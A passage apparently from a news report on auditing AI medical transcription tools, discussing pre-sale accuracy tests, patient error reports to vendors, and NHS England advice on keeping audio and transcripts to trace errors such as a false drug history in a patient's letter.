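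Accuracy tests before sale would catch common errors best, and could easily miss false drug histories if those are rare. Audits after launch have the same weakness unless they are large, but they can also include errors that patients report. If a clinic must pass each report to the vendor and the vendor must investigate it, one patient's complaint could lead to a fix for everyone who uses the product. Duffy said Australia's TGA had found a general lack of this kind of feedback.

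Such an investigation also needs evidence. NHS England suggests that services ask vendors how long they keep audio, transcripts and final outputs for audits. Longer storage might have allowed Green's urologist to tell her how the mention of mushrooms got into her letter, though it would not have prevented the error.
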